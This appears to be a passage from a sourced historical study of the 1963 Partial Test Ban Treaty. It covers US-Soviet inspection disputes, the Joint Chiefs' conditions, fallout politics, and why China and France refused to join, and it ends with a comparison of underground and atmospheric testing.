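Khrushchev did not accept that the number of inspections should depend on earthquakes. In December 1962 he offered two or three because he believed Dean had mentioned two to four. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten, and he offered precautions against inspectors spying on the way to a site. Khrushchev answered in January that inspection was unnecessary and that he had agreed to it only to get a treaty. He regarded his offer as a political concession, so he had little reason to raise it when the Americans asked for more.

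Khrushchev's suspicion of spying had some basis. Eisenhower had spoken in 1959 about the value of getting "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union, and the KGB had recently caught Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who had been passing secrets to the West. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

Kennedy was also under pressure not to concede more. Senator Thomas Dodd complained, in a letter reprinted in the F.A.S. Newsletter, that years of concessions had left the inspection system a hollow shell. Every reduction in inspections that might have tempted Moscow made the treaty harder to get through the Senate. In April 1963 the American and British ambassadors offered Khrushchev 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper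 report from the time. He did not accept.

### Moscow changes its mind

A partial ban had been on offer since Eisenhower proposed one in 1959. Kennedy and Macmillan proposed an atmospheric ban in September 1961 and a complete draft treaty covering the atmosphere, space and the sea in August 1962. The Soviets rejected all three offers. In November 1961 they suggested a treaty for the same three environments, but they also wanted an indefinite halt to underground tests, without inspections. The United States and Britain refused because they would have had to take Moscow's word that it had stopped testing underground.

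Khrushchev dropped that condition on 2 July 1963. At the Moscow talks two weeks later, he said a ban in the three environments met the demands of world opinion. American officials were puzzled. In *Letter from Gen. Taylor to Rusk, July 27*, Taylor (1963) went through the earlier refusals and asked the secretary of state, "Why do the Russians want this treaty now?"

The Soviet refusals count against the view that the nuclear leaders jointly designed the exemption for underground tests. For four years Washington had been willing to accept the exemption, usually as a second choice, while Moscow had held out for a ban on all tests. But the Soviets carried out many atmospheric tests in 1961 and 1962, and they may have needed such tests less afterwards, as American generals suspected.

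### What the generals thought they were losing

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963), the heads of the American armed services, told McNamara in a memorandum of 20 April 1963 that the United States could achieve or keep superiority in all areas of nuclear weapons technology only through "an energetic test program in all environments". The Soviets had a substantial lead in very large bombs, having tested 34 large devices in their latest series alone, and they knew more about the effects of high-altitude explosions. The Chiefs were arguing against the comprehensive treaty then under discussion, and their main objection was that the Soviets could develop important new weapons in secret underground tests while the Americans kept their word.

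A partial ban met that complaint, but the Chiefs still disliked it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) called Khrushchev's proposal "militarily disadvantageous" and said that only overriding non-military reasons could justify it. The United States could not test bombs between 10 and 100 megatons, or use atmospheric tests to find out whether its buried missiles could survive a nuclear attack and its warheads could get through Soviet defences. The Chiefs thought the Soviets would lose less, because they had probably learned much of this already.

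The Chiefs also doubted that monitors could detect everything the treaty would ban. The Soviets might carry out a small test high over the southern hemisphere, a kiloton-sized explosion under water, or an occasional very large one in space without being detected. American intelligence had picked up signs of Soviet atmospheric tests the month before, and the Chiefs cited the government's response to show how hard it would be to act on uncertain evidence. So although detection was much better in these environments than underground, the treaty did not simply ban whatever was easy to detect.

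The most public military objection to the treaty was that it would interfere with missile defence. In August 1963 Teller told a Senate subcommittee that this was "one of the most serious objections" and that the Soviets were ahead in the field. Time's *Defense*, a report on the hearings, also gives McNamara's reply. He listed six things that decide how well a defensive missile system works, including its reaction speed and ability to tell warheads from decoys. Only two, warhead design and resistance to the radar blackout that a nuclear explosion causes, depended on atmospheric tests.

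Kennedy took the Chiefs' opposition seriously because it could have defeated the treaty in the Senate. The John F. Kennedy Library's *Newly Declassified 1963 Presidential Recording Presents Executive Exchange* (2007) quotes him on 9 July, worrying that the Chiefs would meet and declare the ban a threat, and that their verdict would leak while Harriman was in Moscow. On 21 July McNamara suggested a paper on whether the treaty was in the country's interest. McCone, by then head of the CIA, objected that the government had already decided and that a leak would be embarrassing, and McNamara withdrew the idea, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963). Dropping the paper would be odd if the treaty's main attraction was a carefully calculated military advantage, although McNamara had compared the two kinds of ban a year earlier.

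### The price of the Chiefs' support

The Chiefs came round in August. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* accepted the risks on condition that the government adopted four safeguards:

- "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests to improve American weapons;
- modern nuclear laboratories, with research programmes that would attract and keep good scientists;
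- facilities ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly if national security required it or the Soviets broke the treaty;
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, promised all four in public two weeks before the vote.

These promises are the best answer to the claim that the treaty required a large sacrifice. Underground tests would continue, the laboratories would keep their staff, and the country could resume atmospheric tests if it had to. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop nuclear arms by making underground tests routine. The Chiefs themselves played down some of their losses in August. They wrote that they had not previously considered the largest bombs important, and that work on American missile defence did not depend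 on atmospheric tests. They also expected that the Soviets would have to spend heavily to catch up in small weapons. McNamara went further that summer and told Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, that the treaty would leave the United States with nuclear technology that the Soviets could never obtain.

It is hard to know which of these statements to trust. In July the Chiefs had a reason to exaggerate the damage, since they could demand more in return for their support. By August the president needed that support, and McNamara was trying to calm an angry ally. But even in their August statement, the Chiefs wrote that under the treaty the United States could not overtake the Soviets in very large bombs and both countries would end up with poorer missile defences. The safeguards could not restore the banned tests, but they kept the loss small enough for the Chiefs to accept, especially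 as the Chiefs hoped the treaty would divide the Soviet Union from China.

### How fallout changed the choice

None of this explains why Washington was willing to give up atmospheric tests. In *Political Fallout*, the historian Toshihiro Higuchi argues that the treaty began as an arms control measure and also became a pollution control measure. He traces the change to a long dispute over how much harm fallout did and who should decide what was acceptable.

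Governments at first judged the danger of fallout mainly by whether people near a test fell ill. After the Castle Bravo accident in 1954, scientists and the public began to ask how small doses might affect whole populations. In June 1956, committees of American and British scientists published separate reports. The committees agreed that the genetic damage was small but disagreed strongly about the risk of cancer from strontium-90. Since official experts could not agree that fallout was safe, campaigners called for a halt to testing as a precaution. The discovery of highly contaminated rice in Japan added to the alarm.

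During the moratorium, residents and local scientists in places such as Minnesota and Wales began testing their own food. They found contaminated wheat and milk, and officials had to admit that they had too little evidence for their assurances. Higuchi thinks the resulting loss of trust helped persuade the American and British governments to seek an atmospheric ban.

Officials' private discussions show how much public opinion worried them. In April 1958 Dulles asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". Kennedy's officials briefed the Japanese government on the negotiations in 1961 because they needed its help at the United Nations. When the laboratories planned the 1962 atmospheric series, they limited the total yield from fission to reduce fallout. When the treaty reached the Senate, it had wide public approval. Burr and Montford credit this to years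 of campaigning as well as to the White House's own efforts.

An obvious objection is that the superpowers tested more than ever in 1961 and 1962, when the public already knew about strontium-90. Fear of fallout did not stop a government that thought it had urgent military reasons to test. Higuchi replies that some leaders and advisers continued to find fallout morally objectionable throughout these years. His evidence also makes it harder to separate the compromise over fallout from the claim that leaders banned a method they had outgrown. He writes that American opponents of arms control developed underground testing to contain fallout without giving up all tests, and that Soviet scientists, torn between security and the hazards of fallout, also worked on the technique. On this account, the leaders had a substitute in 1963 partly because protest had pushed them to develop one.

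### Macmillan's loophole

Fallout and inspection explain fairly well why the treaty banned atmospheric tests but allowed underground ones. The wish to prevent new nuclear powers explains it less well, because of the loophole that Macmillan pointed out in March 1959. Washington might have closed that loophole in early 1963 by accepting three inspections a year, but it held out for more.

When Kennedy's advisers discussed an atmospheric ban in July 1962, some recognised that a country could develop a bomb through underground tests alone, but they thought the ban was "worth a try". The following February, analysts at the government's disarmament agency wrote that even a test ban would not be a significant obstacle to the spread of nuclear weapons. They hoped it would make other measures easier and put pressure on France and China to stop testing early.

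Macmillan also supported a partial ban despite the loophole. He and Kennedy proposed one in September 1961, two days after the Soviet Union resumed atmospheric tests.

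## Why China and France refused to join

Some American analysts had hoped that a treaty would press France and China to stop testing early. Within a week of the initialling, both governments refused to join. President Charles de Gaulle rejected the treaty at a press conference on 29 July 1963, and the Chinese government denounced it on 31 July. Both complained that the existing nuclear powers would keep their weapons.

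By July 1963, France had tested nuclear weapons in the open air and underground, while China had never tested one. The United States also treated the two countries differently. Within a fortnight that month, Kennedy told his negotiator to ask whether the Soviet Union would help stop the Chinese programme, and offered to help France do without atmospheric tests.

### The bomb Moscow promised

Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan. According to *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), he knew that China could hardly offset American nuclear strength but thought even a few bombs would raise its standing.

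On 15 October 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to supply China with technical data for making nuclear weapons. It also promised a sample bomb and helped plan a plutonium production complex. *Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests* (1965) quotes the Chinese government's complaint that Moscow "unilaterally tore up" the agreement on 20 June 1959. The aid ended before the Soviets had delivered the sample bomb or the key components of the plutonium complex.

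In *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone*, an assessment for India's foreign ministry, Sinha (1964) gives three reasons for the break: Moscow was discussing with Washington how to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, Soviet nuclear weapons already protected China, and a bomb would burden a backward economy. India had lost a border war to China in late 1962, so Sinha was hardly neutral, but his first reason fits the dates, because the test-ban talks in Geneva were in their eighth month when the break came. Chinese leaders could therefore see the 1963 treaty as the second time Moscow had put an understanding with Washington ahead of China's bomb.

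The Chinese carried on alone. In 1958 they had begun building a plant at Lanzhou to enrich uranium, raising the share of the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion. By 1960 they were also building a test site at Lop Nur, in the western desert. American analysts wrongly assumed that the first Chinese bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a fuel plant at Baotou for a place that produced it. They were roughly right about the date, guessing in July 1963 that China might test in early 1964 but would more probably do so later that year or in 1965.

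China's next step was its first nuclear test, which the treaty would have allowed underground. By the rule of thumb American testers used in the 1980s, a 20-kiloton device needs a hole almost 1,100 feet deep, which ordinary miners can dig. Containing the debris while measuring the explosion is harder. The United States did not manage both until the Rainier test, twelve years after its first bomb. China would have had to learn this technique while also finding out whether its bomb worked at all, and it ended up holding its first test in the open air.

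### "A big fraud"

In its statement of 31 July, the Chinese government called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". A week later its ambassador in Warsaw, Wang Bingnan, explained the charge to his American counterpart, John Cabot. The two governments had no diplomatic relations and used meetings between these ambassadors to talk. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963) reports Wang's argument that the nuclear powers could use the treaty to consolidate their monopoly. He said the treaty made it legal for the United States to keep producing weapons and testing them underground while "binding hands of peace-loving countries".

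Beijing was at least as angry with Moscow. While the treaty was still a draft, Chinese officials had warned the Soviets not to "act for China" by accepting an obligation not to make nuclear weapons. The Soviets answered that the whole socialist camp already protected China. On 15 August a Chinese spokesman called it chauvinistic to claim that socialist countries depended on Soviet nuclear power for their survival. His objection had some force, since the Soviets had cancelled a military agreement with China in 1959 and could cancel another.

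The Chinese government also made a proposal of its own. Premier Zhou Enlai sent it to the world's heads of government on 2 August, in a letter that Peking Review (1963) printed in full. All countries would promise to destroy their nuclear weapons and the means of delivering them, and to close their nuclear research, testing and manufacturing establishments. A world summit would discuss the plan, which began with four measures:

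- close all military bases on foreign soil and withdraw nuclear weapons from abroad;
- create zones free of nuclear weapons in Central Europe, Africa, Latin America, and an Asian and Pacific region that included the United States and the Soviet Union;
- stop exporting and importing nuclear weapons and the technical data for making them;
- end all nuclear tests, including underground ones.

The first three measures would have required little of China, which had no nuclear weapons or foreign bases to give up and was no longer receiving data from Moscow. The fourth would have stopped the Chinese programme just short of its first explosion, but only if the United States accepted a package that also required it to leave its bases in Japan, South Korea and Western Europe. Beijing could be confident that Washington would refuse. Like the leaders, states that are behind can propose limits that fall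 mainly on others.

Sinha thought the proposal was a tactic to give China a popular justification for building its own bomb once others had refused to disarm. He noted that Chinese leaders had called for a nuclear-free Asia several times since 1958 without promising to renounce nuclear weapons themselves. He also quoted Foreign Minister Chen Yi, who told Japanese journalists in October 1963 that nuclear weapons were "a mark of a first-class power" and that China's prestige required tests.

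Taiwan gave Beijing another reason to stay out. The rival government there joined the treaty on 23 August, and a week later the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, wrote that signing would have led China into a "two Chinas" trap. The treaty's exemption for underground tests gave the Chinese a good argument against it, but in November 1964, after China's first test, the newspaper made clear that the country would not join even a treaty that banned underground tests as well.

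China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. The government's statement that day, reproduced in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *China Gets the Bomb, 1964* (1964), again called the test ban treaty a fraud and said American nuclear threats had forced China to arm. It promised that China would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* adds that Beijing again asked for a world summit, this time proposing a more modest first step in which states that had nuclear weapons, or would soon have them, would agree not to use them.

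### Washington's Chinese target

Beijing was largely right about American motives. On 22 January 1963 Kennedy told the National Security Council that the "primary purpose" of the test-ban negotiations was "to halt or delay the development of an atomic capability" by China. He expected China to be America's main antagonist from the late 1960s, and he thought a treaty without China would mean little. His statement is the strongest evidence for the view that the treaty was a way to hold back states still catching up. But he made it six months before the Moscow talks, when the negotiators were still working on a comprehensive ban.

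Kennedy's advisers doubted that China would sign anything. McNamara wrote in February that the Soviet Union was no more likely to press China into signing than the United States was to join the Soviets in pressing France to give up its programme. The day after Kennedy's remarks, Averell Harriman wrote to him that if the two superpowers agreed on a test ban, "together we could compel China to stop nuclear development", and that they could threaten to destroy its facilities if necessary.

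The Pentagon then asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how to make China accept a test ban. In April, the Chiefs responded with options ranging from diplomatic pressure and trade incentives to sabotage, blockade, air attack and the use of a single tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman, called it "unrealistic to use overt military force", because China might not keep its word if it signed under threat. The Chiefs thought Soviet cooperation would make coercion more effective, but doubted Moscow would be interested.

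Civilian officials tried anyway, and in May McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, invited the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to talk privately about the Chinese programme. Dobrynin turned the conversation to the Multilateral Force, a planned NATO fleet of nuclear missiles in which West Germany would have a share. In June Kennedy raised the possibility of giving up that fleet as part of an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, objected that too many allies were involved. William Foster, the head of the disarmament agency, later recalled the president wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese plants. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) cites another Foster remark as evidence that officials were interested in arranging an "accidental" bombing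 with Moscow.

On 15 July, soon after Harriman reached Moscow, Kennedy sent him a message saying that even a small Chinese nuclear force "could be very dangerous to us all". Harriman was to find out what Khrushchev thought about limiting or preventing the Chinese programme, and whether he would take action himself or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant a military strike. Bundy later dismissed the White House discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Burr and Richelson dispute this, citing the contingency plan for a conventional attack that the Pentagon requested on 31 July, six days after negotiators initialled the treaty.

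Khrushchev would not discuss joint action against China. He denied that a Chinese bomb would threaten the Soviet Union and predicted that China would become "more restrained" once it had one, since countries without nuclear weapons shouted loudest. He also said he could not agree to isolate Beijing while France refused to join the treaty. Burr and Richelson suggest that domestic politics constrained him too. A Chinese delegation led by Deng Xiaoping had just broken off bitter talks in Moscow, and Khrushchev could hardly work with an American envoy to plan action against a fellow communist state.

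On 18 July Harriman reported, in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, a theory that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign so that China would stand alone, which would help Moscow compete with Beijing for influence in Africa and Asia. Yuri Zhukov, *Pravda*'s foreign editor, had told Harriman that "all 130 countries" should join and that poorer nations would then press China hard. Harriman thought the theory still too vague to guide his tactics. A few days later the wife of Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko told the American ambassador at a reception that Moscow needed the treaty as a basis for calling the Chinese "to account" after their first nuclear explosion.

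So both superpowers wanted to use the treaty against China, but they had not agreed on a joint plan. When Peking Radio claimed that they were trying "to bind China hand and foot", the State Department called the broadcast propaganda and denied any collusion, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*. The denial was accurate but misleading, because Washington did want to use the treaty against China.

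The treaty was a weak tool for this purpose because it could not bind a country that refused to sign, and it let signatories test underground. Its sponsors could only hope to make a Chinese test embarrassing and to keep their own freedom to act if one took place. In February, according to Burr and Montford's summary, analysts at the disarmament agency suggested a withdrawal clause that would take effect only after two or three years, so that France could "finish testing before the Chinese really got started". The final treaty had no such delay, but the suggestion shows that at least some officials distinguished between countries behind in nuclear development that they could tolerate and those they wanted to stop.

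American officials kept discussing sabotage and commando raids into 1964. Burr and Richelson report in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001) that by that September, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers opposed any unprovoked attack by the United States alone. They still saw possibilities for joint action with the Soviets, but the Soviets remained unresponsive, and China tested without interference in October.

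### De Gaulle's reasons

De Gaulle called the treaty harmless. Time's *Cold War*, a report on his press conference, quotes him as saying that it "cannot inconvenience anybody, and in any case, not us". He said it would neither remove the danger of nuclear war nor slow the arms race, and that France would continue to equip itself with the same "means of immeasurable destruction" that the other powers had. If France gave up its nuclear force, he said, it would no longer control its own security and independence.

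He also objected to how the leaders had reached their agreement. The "Anglo-Saxons" and the Soviets were discussing a non-aggression pact for Europe without the Europeans, and he compared this to the Yalta conference of 1945, which had settled the fate of Eastern Europe in France's absence. Like the Chinese, he made a counter-proposal. He wanted the four nuclear powers to meet to discuss practical disarmament, such as dismantling the missiles and aircraft that carried nuclear weapons. According to *Time*, he knew there was virtually no chance of this.

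His claim that the treaty would not inconvenience France was partly true. Between February 1960 and April 1961, France tested four bombs above ground at Reggane, in the Algerian Sahara. African governments protested about the fallout, and in November 1961 the French began testing in tunnels under a granite mountain at In Ekker, farther south. They had carried out four underground tests by July 1963. One of them, in May 1962, broke out of its tunnel and released a radioactive cloud over the spectators, including two government ministers. Even so, France had moved to underground testing, which the treaty allowed, nearly two years before the treaty took effect.

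### Why France still wanted the open air

France would soon lose the place where it tested underground. Algeria became independent in July 1962, and its agreement with France let the French use the Saharan test sites for only five more years. De Gaulle's government was already preparing a new site on remote atolls in French Polynesia. It could explode bombs over the sea there long before its crews could drill and seal shafts in the coral and volcanic rock.

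The larger problem was the hydrogen bomb. In 1963 France had only fission bombs, which get their energy from splitting heavy atoms. Its physicists had not yet found a workable design for the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, which the three treaty powers already had. By the American rule of thumb, a one-megaton underground test needs a hole 4,000 feet deep, nearly four times the depth needed for 20 kilotons.

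A team working on its first hydrogen bomb also can't be sure how large the explosion will be. Even experienced American designers badly underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo. In the open air, an unexpectedly large explosion spreads fallout much farther than planned. Underground, it can also burst through the rock above and destroy the instruments, so a cautious team has to dig deep enough for the largest yield it can imagine. France tested its first hydrogen bomb over the Pacific in August 1968.

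France also needed lighter warheads. Early in 1963, Time's *France* put the weight of the country's existing warheads at 1,543 pounds, twice the payload of Polaris, the American submarine missile. France could do some of the work of shrinking them underground, but a ban on atmospheric tests would still have hampered its next generation of weapons much more than its existing one. That may be why de Gaulle could call the treaty harmless and yet refuse to sign it.

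### An offer in vague words

Kennedy wanted France in the treaty partly because Moscow might use further French tests as an excuse to withdraw, and because Khrushchev was already citing France as a reason not to put pressure on China. At the talks, Gromyko called France a "special case", a nuclear power though "perhaps not very important one", according to the State Department's *Telegram 274 from Moscow, July 23*.

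The first hint of compensation came on 15 June, when Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Paris, told the French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, that a test-ban agreement would have to take account of France's needs. Speaking only for himself, Bohlen added that if France gave up technical advances by joining, the United States would discuss what it could do to help. Couve found this "interesting", according to a State Department note.

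The French had reason to expect American nuclear help to come with conditions. In December 1962, in Nassau in the Bahamas, Kennedy had promised Britain Polaris missiles if it assigned its Polaris submarines to NATO. He then offered France similar terms. De Gaulle at first called the offer "interesting and important" but rejected it publicly on 14 January 1963.

Kennedy's new offer was deliberately vague. An early draft of his letter to de Gaulle promised to explore how "the necessary technical information could be made available for your program". Bohlen worried that the text's "fuzziness" might lead the French to complain later if the help turned out to be narrow. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* records that on 23 July Kennedy and his advisers decided not to make it more precise. They also cut a sentence about not dismaying the allies, because Kennedy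 believed mentioning the allies would be "a red rag to the General".

The embassy delivered the letter on 25 July, four days before the press conference. Kennedy's *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle* no longer contains the promise of technical information. Kennedy acknowledged that joining the treaty would end France's use of "one means of acquiring information relevant to nuclear weapons", and wrote that the United States would "explore alternatives which might make French testing in these three environments unnecessary". He did not mention NATO or any other condition, and asked de Gaulle only to keep his decision open until the three Western governments had talked.

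### Ball's case against paying

George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, had tried to stop the letter. *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy, July 22* first gave a fair summary of the case for an offer. The case was that de Gaulle would not sign unless he received what he would otherwise learn from tests, that it seemed unfair to refuse France when the United States had already helped Britain, and that Khrushchev accepted that France was a nuclear power.

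Ball did not believe that French tests would wreck the treaty. Harriman's team thought the Soviets very much wanted an agreement, and Moscow would have trouble persuading anyone that a French bomb threatened its supreme interests. If most of the world had signed, Ball wrote, the "rotten eggs would fall, with considerable precision, on France". But American help for France would bring Soviet charges of bad faith and give the Chinese a reason to demand the same from Moscow. Ball thought such help would seem to work against the treaty if its main purpose was to frustrate China.

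West Germany worried Ball most. Washington would be asking the Germans to go without nuclear weapons permanently while American scientists helped France build them. He thought the years between the world wars had shown that Germany became dangerous when it was isolated and aggrieved. He doubted that the United States could give France a little information and then stop. He thought they would probably drift into a nuclear partnership like the one Washington had with Britain, and German resentment would grow.

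He also expected poorer countries to accuse the United States of hypocrisy for helping a former colonial power to arm while presenting the treaty as a way to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Chinese could say that white Western nations shared the bomb only with one another. Most of this damage would occur even if de Gaulle refused, because the offer alone would show that Washington was willing to share.

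Ball was sure that a French nuclear force did not serve American interests. If it had, he could have accepted all these drawbacks. De Gaulle wanted weapons he could use when France and the United States disagreed, and slow, expensive progress toward them might make him more cooperative. If Kennedy insisted on an offer, Ball wrote, it should say from the start that France would have to commit its force to NATO at least as firmly as Britain had. A clear offer that de Gaulle rejected would do less harm than a vague one that made him feel cheated later.

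### The answer from Paris

By 1 August, de Gaulle's press conference was the only response Kennedy had received. That day Kennedy told reporters that help for France would depend on its cooperation, a condition he had left out of his letter. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. May Offer Nuclear Assistance To France* took this to mean cooperation in NATO's nuclear defence. Kennedy also said he recognised France as a nuclear power under American law, which allowed the United States to share weapons secrets only with allies that had made substantial progress of their own.

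De Gaulle then refused in writing. In the central passage of his reply, which Burr and Montford quote from the American diplomatic record, he wrote that France could not accept help from any government "without conditions which would limit right to use such weapons", as this would be "incompatible with sovereignty". The wording is garbled, but he clearly assumed that help would come with limits on the use of French weapons, and he would not accept those limits.

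On 30 July, the CIA told the Joint Chiefs that France would probably stay out of the treaty even if it received "complete designs and materials". Another offer was under discussion in August, when Ball wrote *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle* (1963). According to the archive's summary, he argued that de Gaulle would accept help only without political conditions, and that such help would endanger American interests in Europe and NATO.

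In the worked example, help from the leader only reduces what a state behind loses by giving up atmospheric tests. De Gaulle, who refused such help, also counted dependence on the supplier as a loss, and more information would not have reduced it. Britain had accepted American secrets in 1958 because it wanted a close partnership with Washington, while France was building a nuclear force so that it would not have to rely on one. China's experience after 1957 suggests that de Gaulle was right to be wary, since a supplier can withdraw its help halfway through.

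Ball's memorandum also explains why leaders find it hard to offer help without conditions. If a ban is meant mainly to stop fallout, a leader can give test data to a less advanced state without defeating the ban's purpose, because fewer bombs will explode in the open air. If the ban is meant to limit the number of nuclear powers, sharing that data helps to create another one. Kennedy wanted both, and he tried to reconcile them by offering help to France, an ally, while isolating China. Nobody offered China anything in return for joining.

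Kennedy never made France an unconditional offer, so it is impossible to know whether one would have brought France in. Ball would have preferred to say nothing about technology and let other countries' enthusiasm for the treaty wear down de Gaulle's resistance. He was right that Moscow would stay in the treaty despite French tests. He also expected French opposition to weaken as more states signed, but France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974.

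## Whether underground tests could replace atmospheric ones

In his letter to de Gaulle, Kennedy assumed that something could replace atmospheric tests. The rival accounts of the treaty first disagree about whether that was true for the signatories themselves. If they could learn nearly everything they wanted to know from underground tests, they gave up little in 1963. How much they gave up depends on what their testers were trying to find out.

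### What testers could learn underground

A nuclear bomb releases almost all its energy in about a millionth of a second, before the surrounding air or rock can affect what happens inside it. Designers can therefore study how a bomb works underground about as well as in the open air. Instruments beside the bomb measure its radiation and send the readings along cables before the explosion destroys the equipment. Afterwards, samples of melted rock show how much of the nuclear fuel reacted. These measurements give the yield, and dividing it by the bomb's known weight gives the yield-to-weight ratio.

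A hydrogen bomb uses a small fission bomb, the primary, to set off a second stage that supplies most of the energy. Some hydrogen bombs are too powerful to test underground at full size, but testers can explode the primary alone or build a version with a weaker second stage. In *Letter From Secretary of Defense McNamara to the President’s Adviser on Disarmament*, written in July 1961 while the moratorium still held, McNamara urged the government to prepare for new tests. He proposed underground tests "at fractional yields" to make sure that new warheads for the Polaris, Minuteman and Skybolt missiles would work.

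McNamara also wanted to know more about weapon effects, some of which underground tests can reproduce. For a planned test called Hard Hat, crews had dug tunnels in hard rock and lined them with different materials to find out which would survive a nearby explosion. The United States was spending hundreds of millions of dollars on underground structures without knowing whether the designs were strong enough.

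Another planned test would imitate an explosion in space. Space has no air to carry a blast, so a bomb there damages an incoming warhead mainly with X-rays, which air at ground level quickly absorbs. The testers wanted to lay an 800-foot steel pipe underground, pump out the air and explode a bomb at one end, so that the X-rays would reach nose cones and other targets inside. The results would help them estimate how close to a warhead Nike Zeus, the army's anti-missile missile, had to explode to destroy it.

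Soviet testers used similar methods. *The Containment of Soviet Underground Nuclear Explosions* (Adushkin and Leith, 2001) describes experiments that sent a beam of radiation down a tunnel to military equipment at the entrance. The testers sealed the tunnel immediately afterwards to protect the equipment from debris and keep the radioactivity in.

Underground tests could not reproduce radar blackout. A high-altitude explosion knocks electrons loose from the air over an area that can be hundreds of miles wide, and the free electrons absorb and bend radio waves. Measuring how far the blackout spreads and how long it lasts requires a test in the atmosphere. The last American series before the moratorium had included just two high-yield tests of this kind, and McNamara thought they had shown how much remained unknown. Underground tests also could not expose a missile silo to all the effects of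 an attack at once, including the blast in the air above it.

The largest bombs were also too powerful to test underground at full yield. By the American rule of thumb for depth, a 35-megaton test would need a hole about 13,000 feet deep, and a 100-megaton test would need one about 18,600 feet deep, or three and a half miles.

### Cost and preparation

McNamara proposed 44 tests over two years, after six months of preparation. The first 15 would all be underground. Ten of the later ones might take place in the atmosphere, on the surface or under water, but he was willing to drop these for political reasons. He thought the last six, at very high altitude or in space, were much more important, and had scheduled them last only because they took so long to prepare. At least 28 of the 44 tests would therefore be underground. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission drew up this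 plan before anyone had agreed to give up atmospheric testing.

The series would cost about $465 million, not counting the nuclear material. The Defense Department's share was $150 million, and more than half of that was for the high-altitude and space tests, with their rockets and instruments. If there were six such tests, they cost the department more than $12 million each. Hard Hat would cost it about $3 million, and the vacuum-pipe test needed another $5 million beyond the tunnel and shaft already dug. These figures exclude the Atomic Energy Commission's costs for each test, but they suggest that underground testing, usually the more expensive method, could be cheaper than testing in space.

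Instruments were also easier to place underground. Soviet testers put sensors in niches along the tunnel walls, with the recording equipment near the entrance or within a kilometre of it. For a high-altitude test, crews had to launch the bomb on a rocket and take measurements across a huge volume of sky.

Underground tests could also be quicker to arrange if the tunnels were ready. When the moratorium broke down, the United States was testing underground again by 15 September 1961 (U.S. Department of Energy, *United States Nuclear Tests*, 2015), more than seven months before its new atmospheric tests began. Kennedy had political reasons to delay the atmospheric tests, but they also required ships, aircraft and Pacific islands.

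### McNamara before the Senate

When McNamara defended the treaty to senators on 13 August 1963, he said the United States was clearly ahead in the yield-to-weight ratio of small and intermediate weapons, according to Realtime1960s' *Highlights of Secretary McNamara’s Senate Testimony Today*. He conceded that the Soviets appeared to be "technologically more advanced than we are in the high-yield range". He estimated that a device they had exploded yielded 60 megatons, and he thought they could turn it into a 100-megaton weapon.

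Time reported McNamara's estimate that the United States could develop a 50-to-60-megaton bomb for the B-52 without further tests, and a 35-megaton warhead for the Titan II missile with underground tests. The treaty would prevent it from developing a 100-megaton bomb. The missile warhead needed tests despite its smaller yield, probably because a missile can carry less weight than a bomber, so its warhead must produce more yield per pound. Testing that warhead at full yield underground was hardly practical, so McNamara presumably meant tests of its parts or of a weaker version.

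McNamara did not want a 100-megaton bomb anyway. He argued that several smaller weapons would do more damage and overwhelm any defence. The area that a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the yield, so a bomb ten times as powerful destroys an area only about 4.6 times as large:

10^(2/3) ≈ 4.6

Five 10-megaton warheads would therefore do slightly more damage than one 100-megaton warhead, with half the total yield. *Time*'s estimate that two would do almost as much is too high.

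Against a buried missile, accuracy matters even more. A common measure of a warhead's power to destroy such a target is

yield^(2/3) ÷ (miss distance)²

Doubling the yield multiplies this by 1.59, and cutting the miss distance by a fifth multiplies it by 1.56. That agrees with a Pentagon assumption, mentioned in *Time*, that a 20 per cent gain in accuracy was worth as much as doubling the yield. Engineers can improve a missile's accuracy without any nuclear tests.

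McNamara was trying to win votes for the treaty, so the problems he admitted deserve more weight than his assurances. He acknowledged "uncertainties" in the design of the Minuteman silos, which had never been exposed to a real nuclear explosion. On blackout, he said only that American engineers would be able to "design around the remaining uncertainties".

The head of the CIA had been much less confident six weeks earlier. In *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone to Secretary of Defense*, McCone (1963) concluded that a test ban would leave the United States at a disadvantage in strategic weapons. The Soviets would keep their lead in weapons of 13 to 100 megatons, weighing between 6,000 and 25,000 pounds. He estimated that they already had missile warheads of about 25 megatons. Such weapons could burn vast areas if exploded at high altitude, but he did not think they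 would be useful against hardened missile sites.

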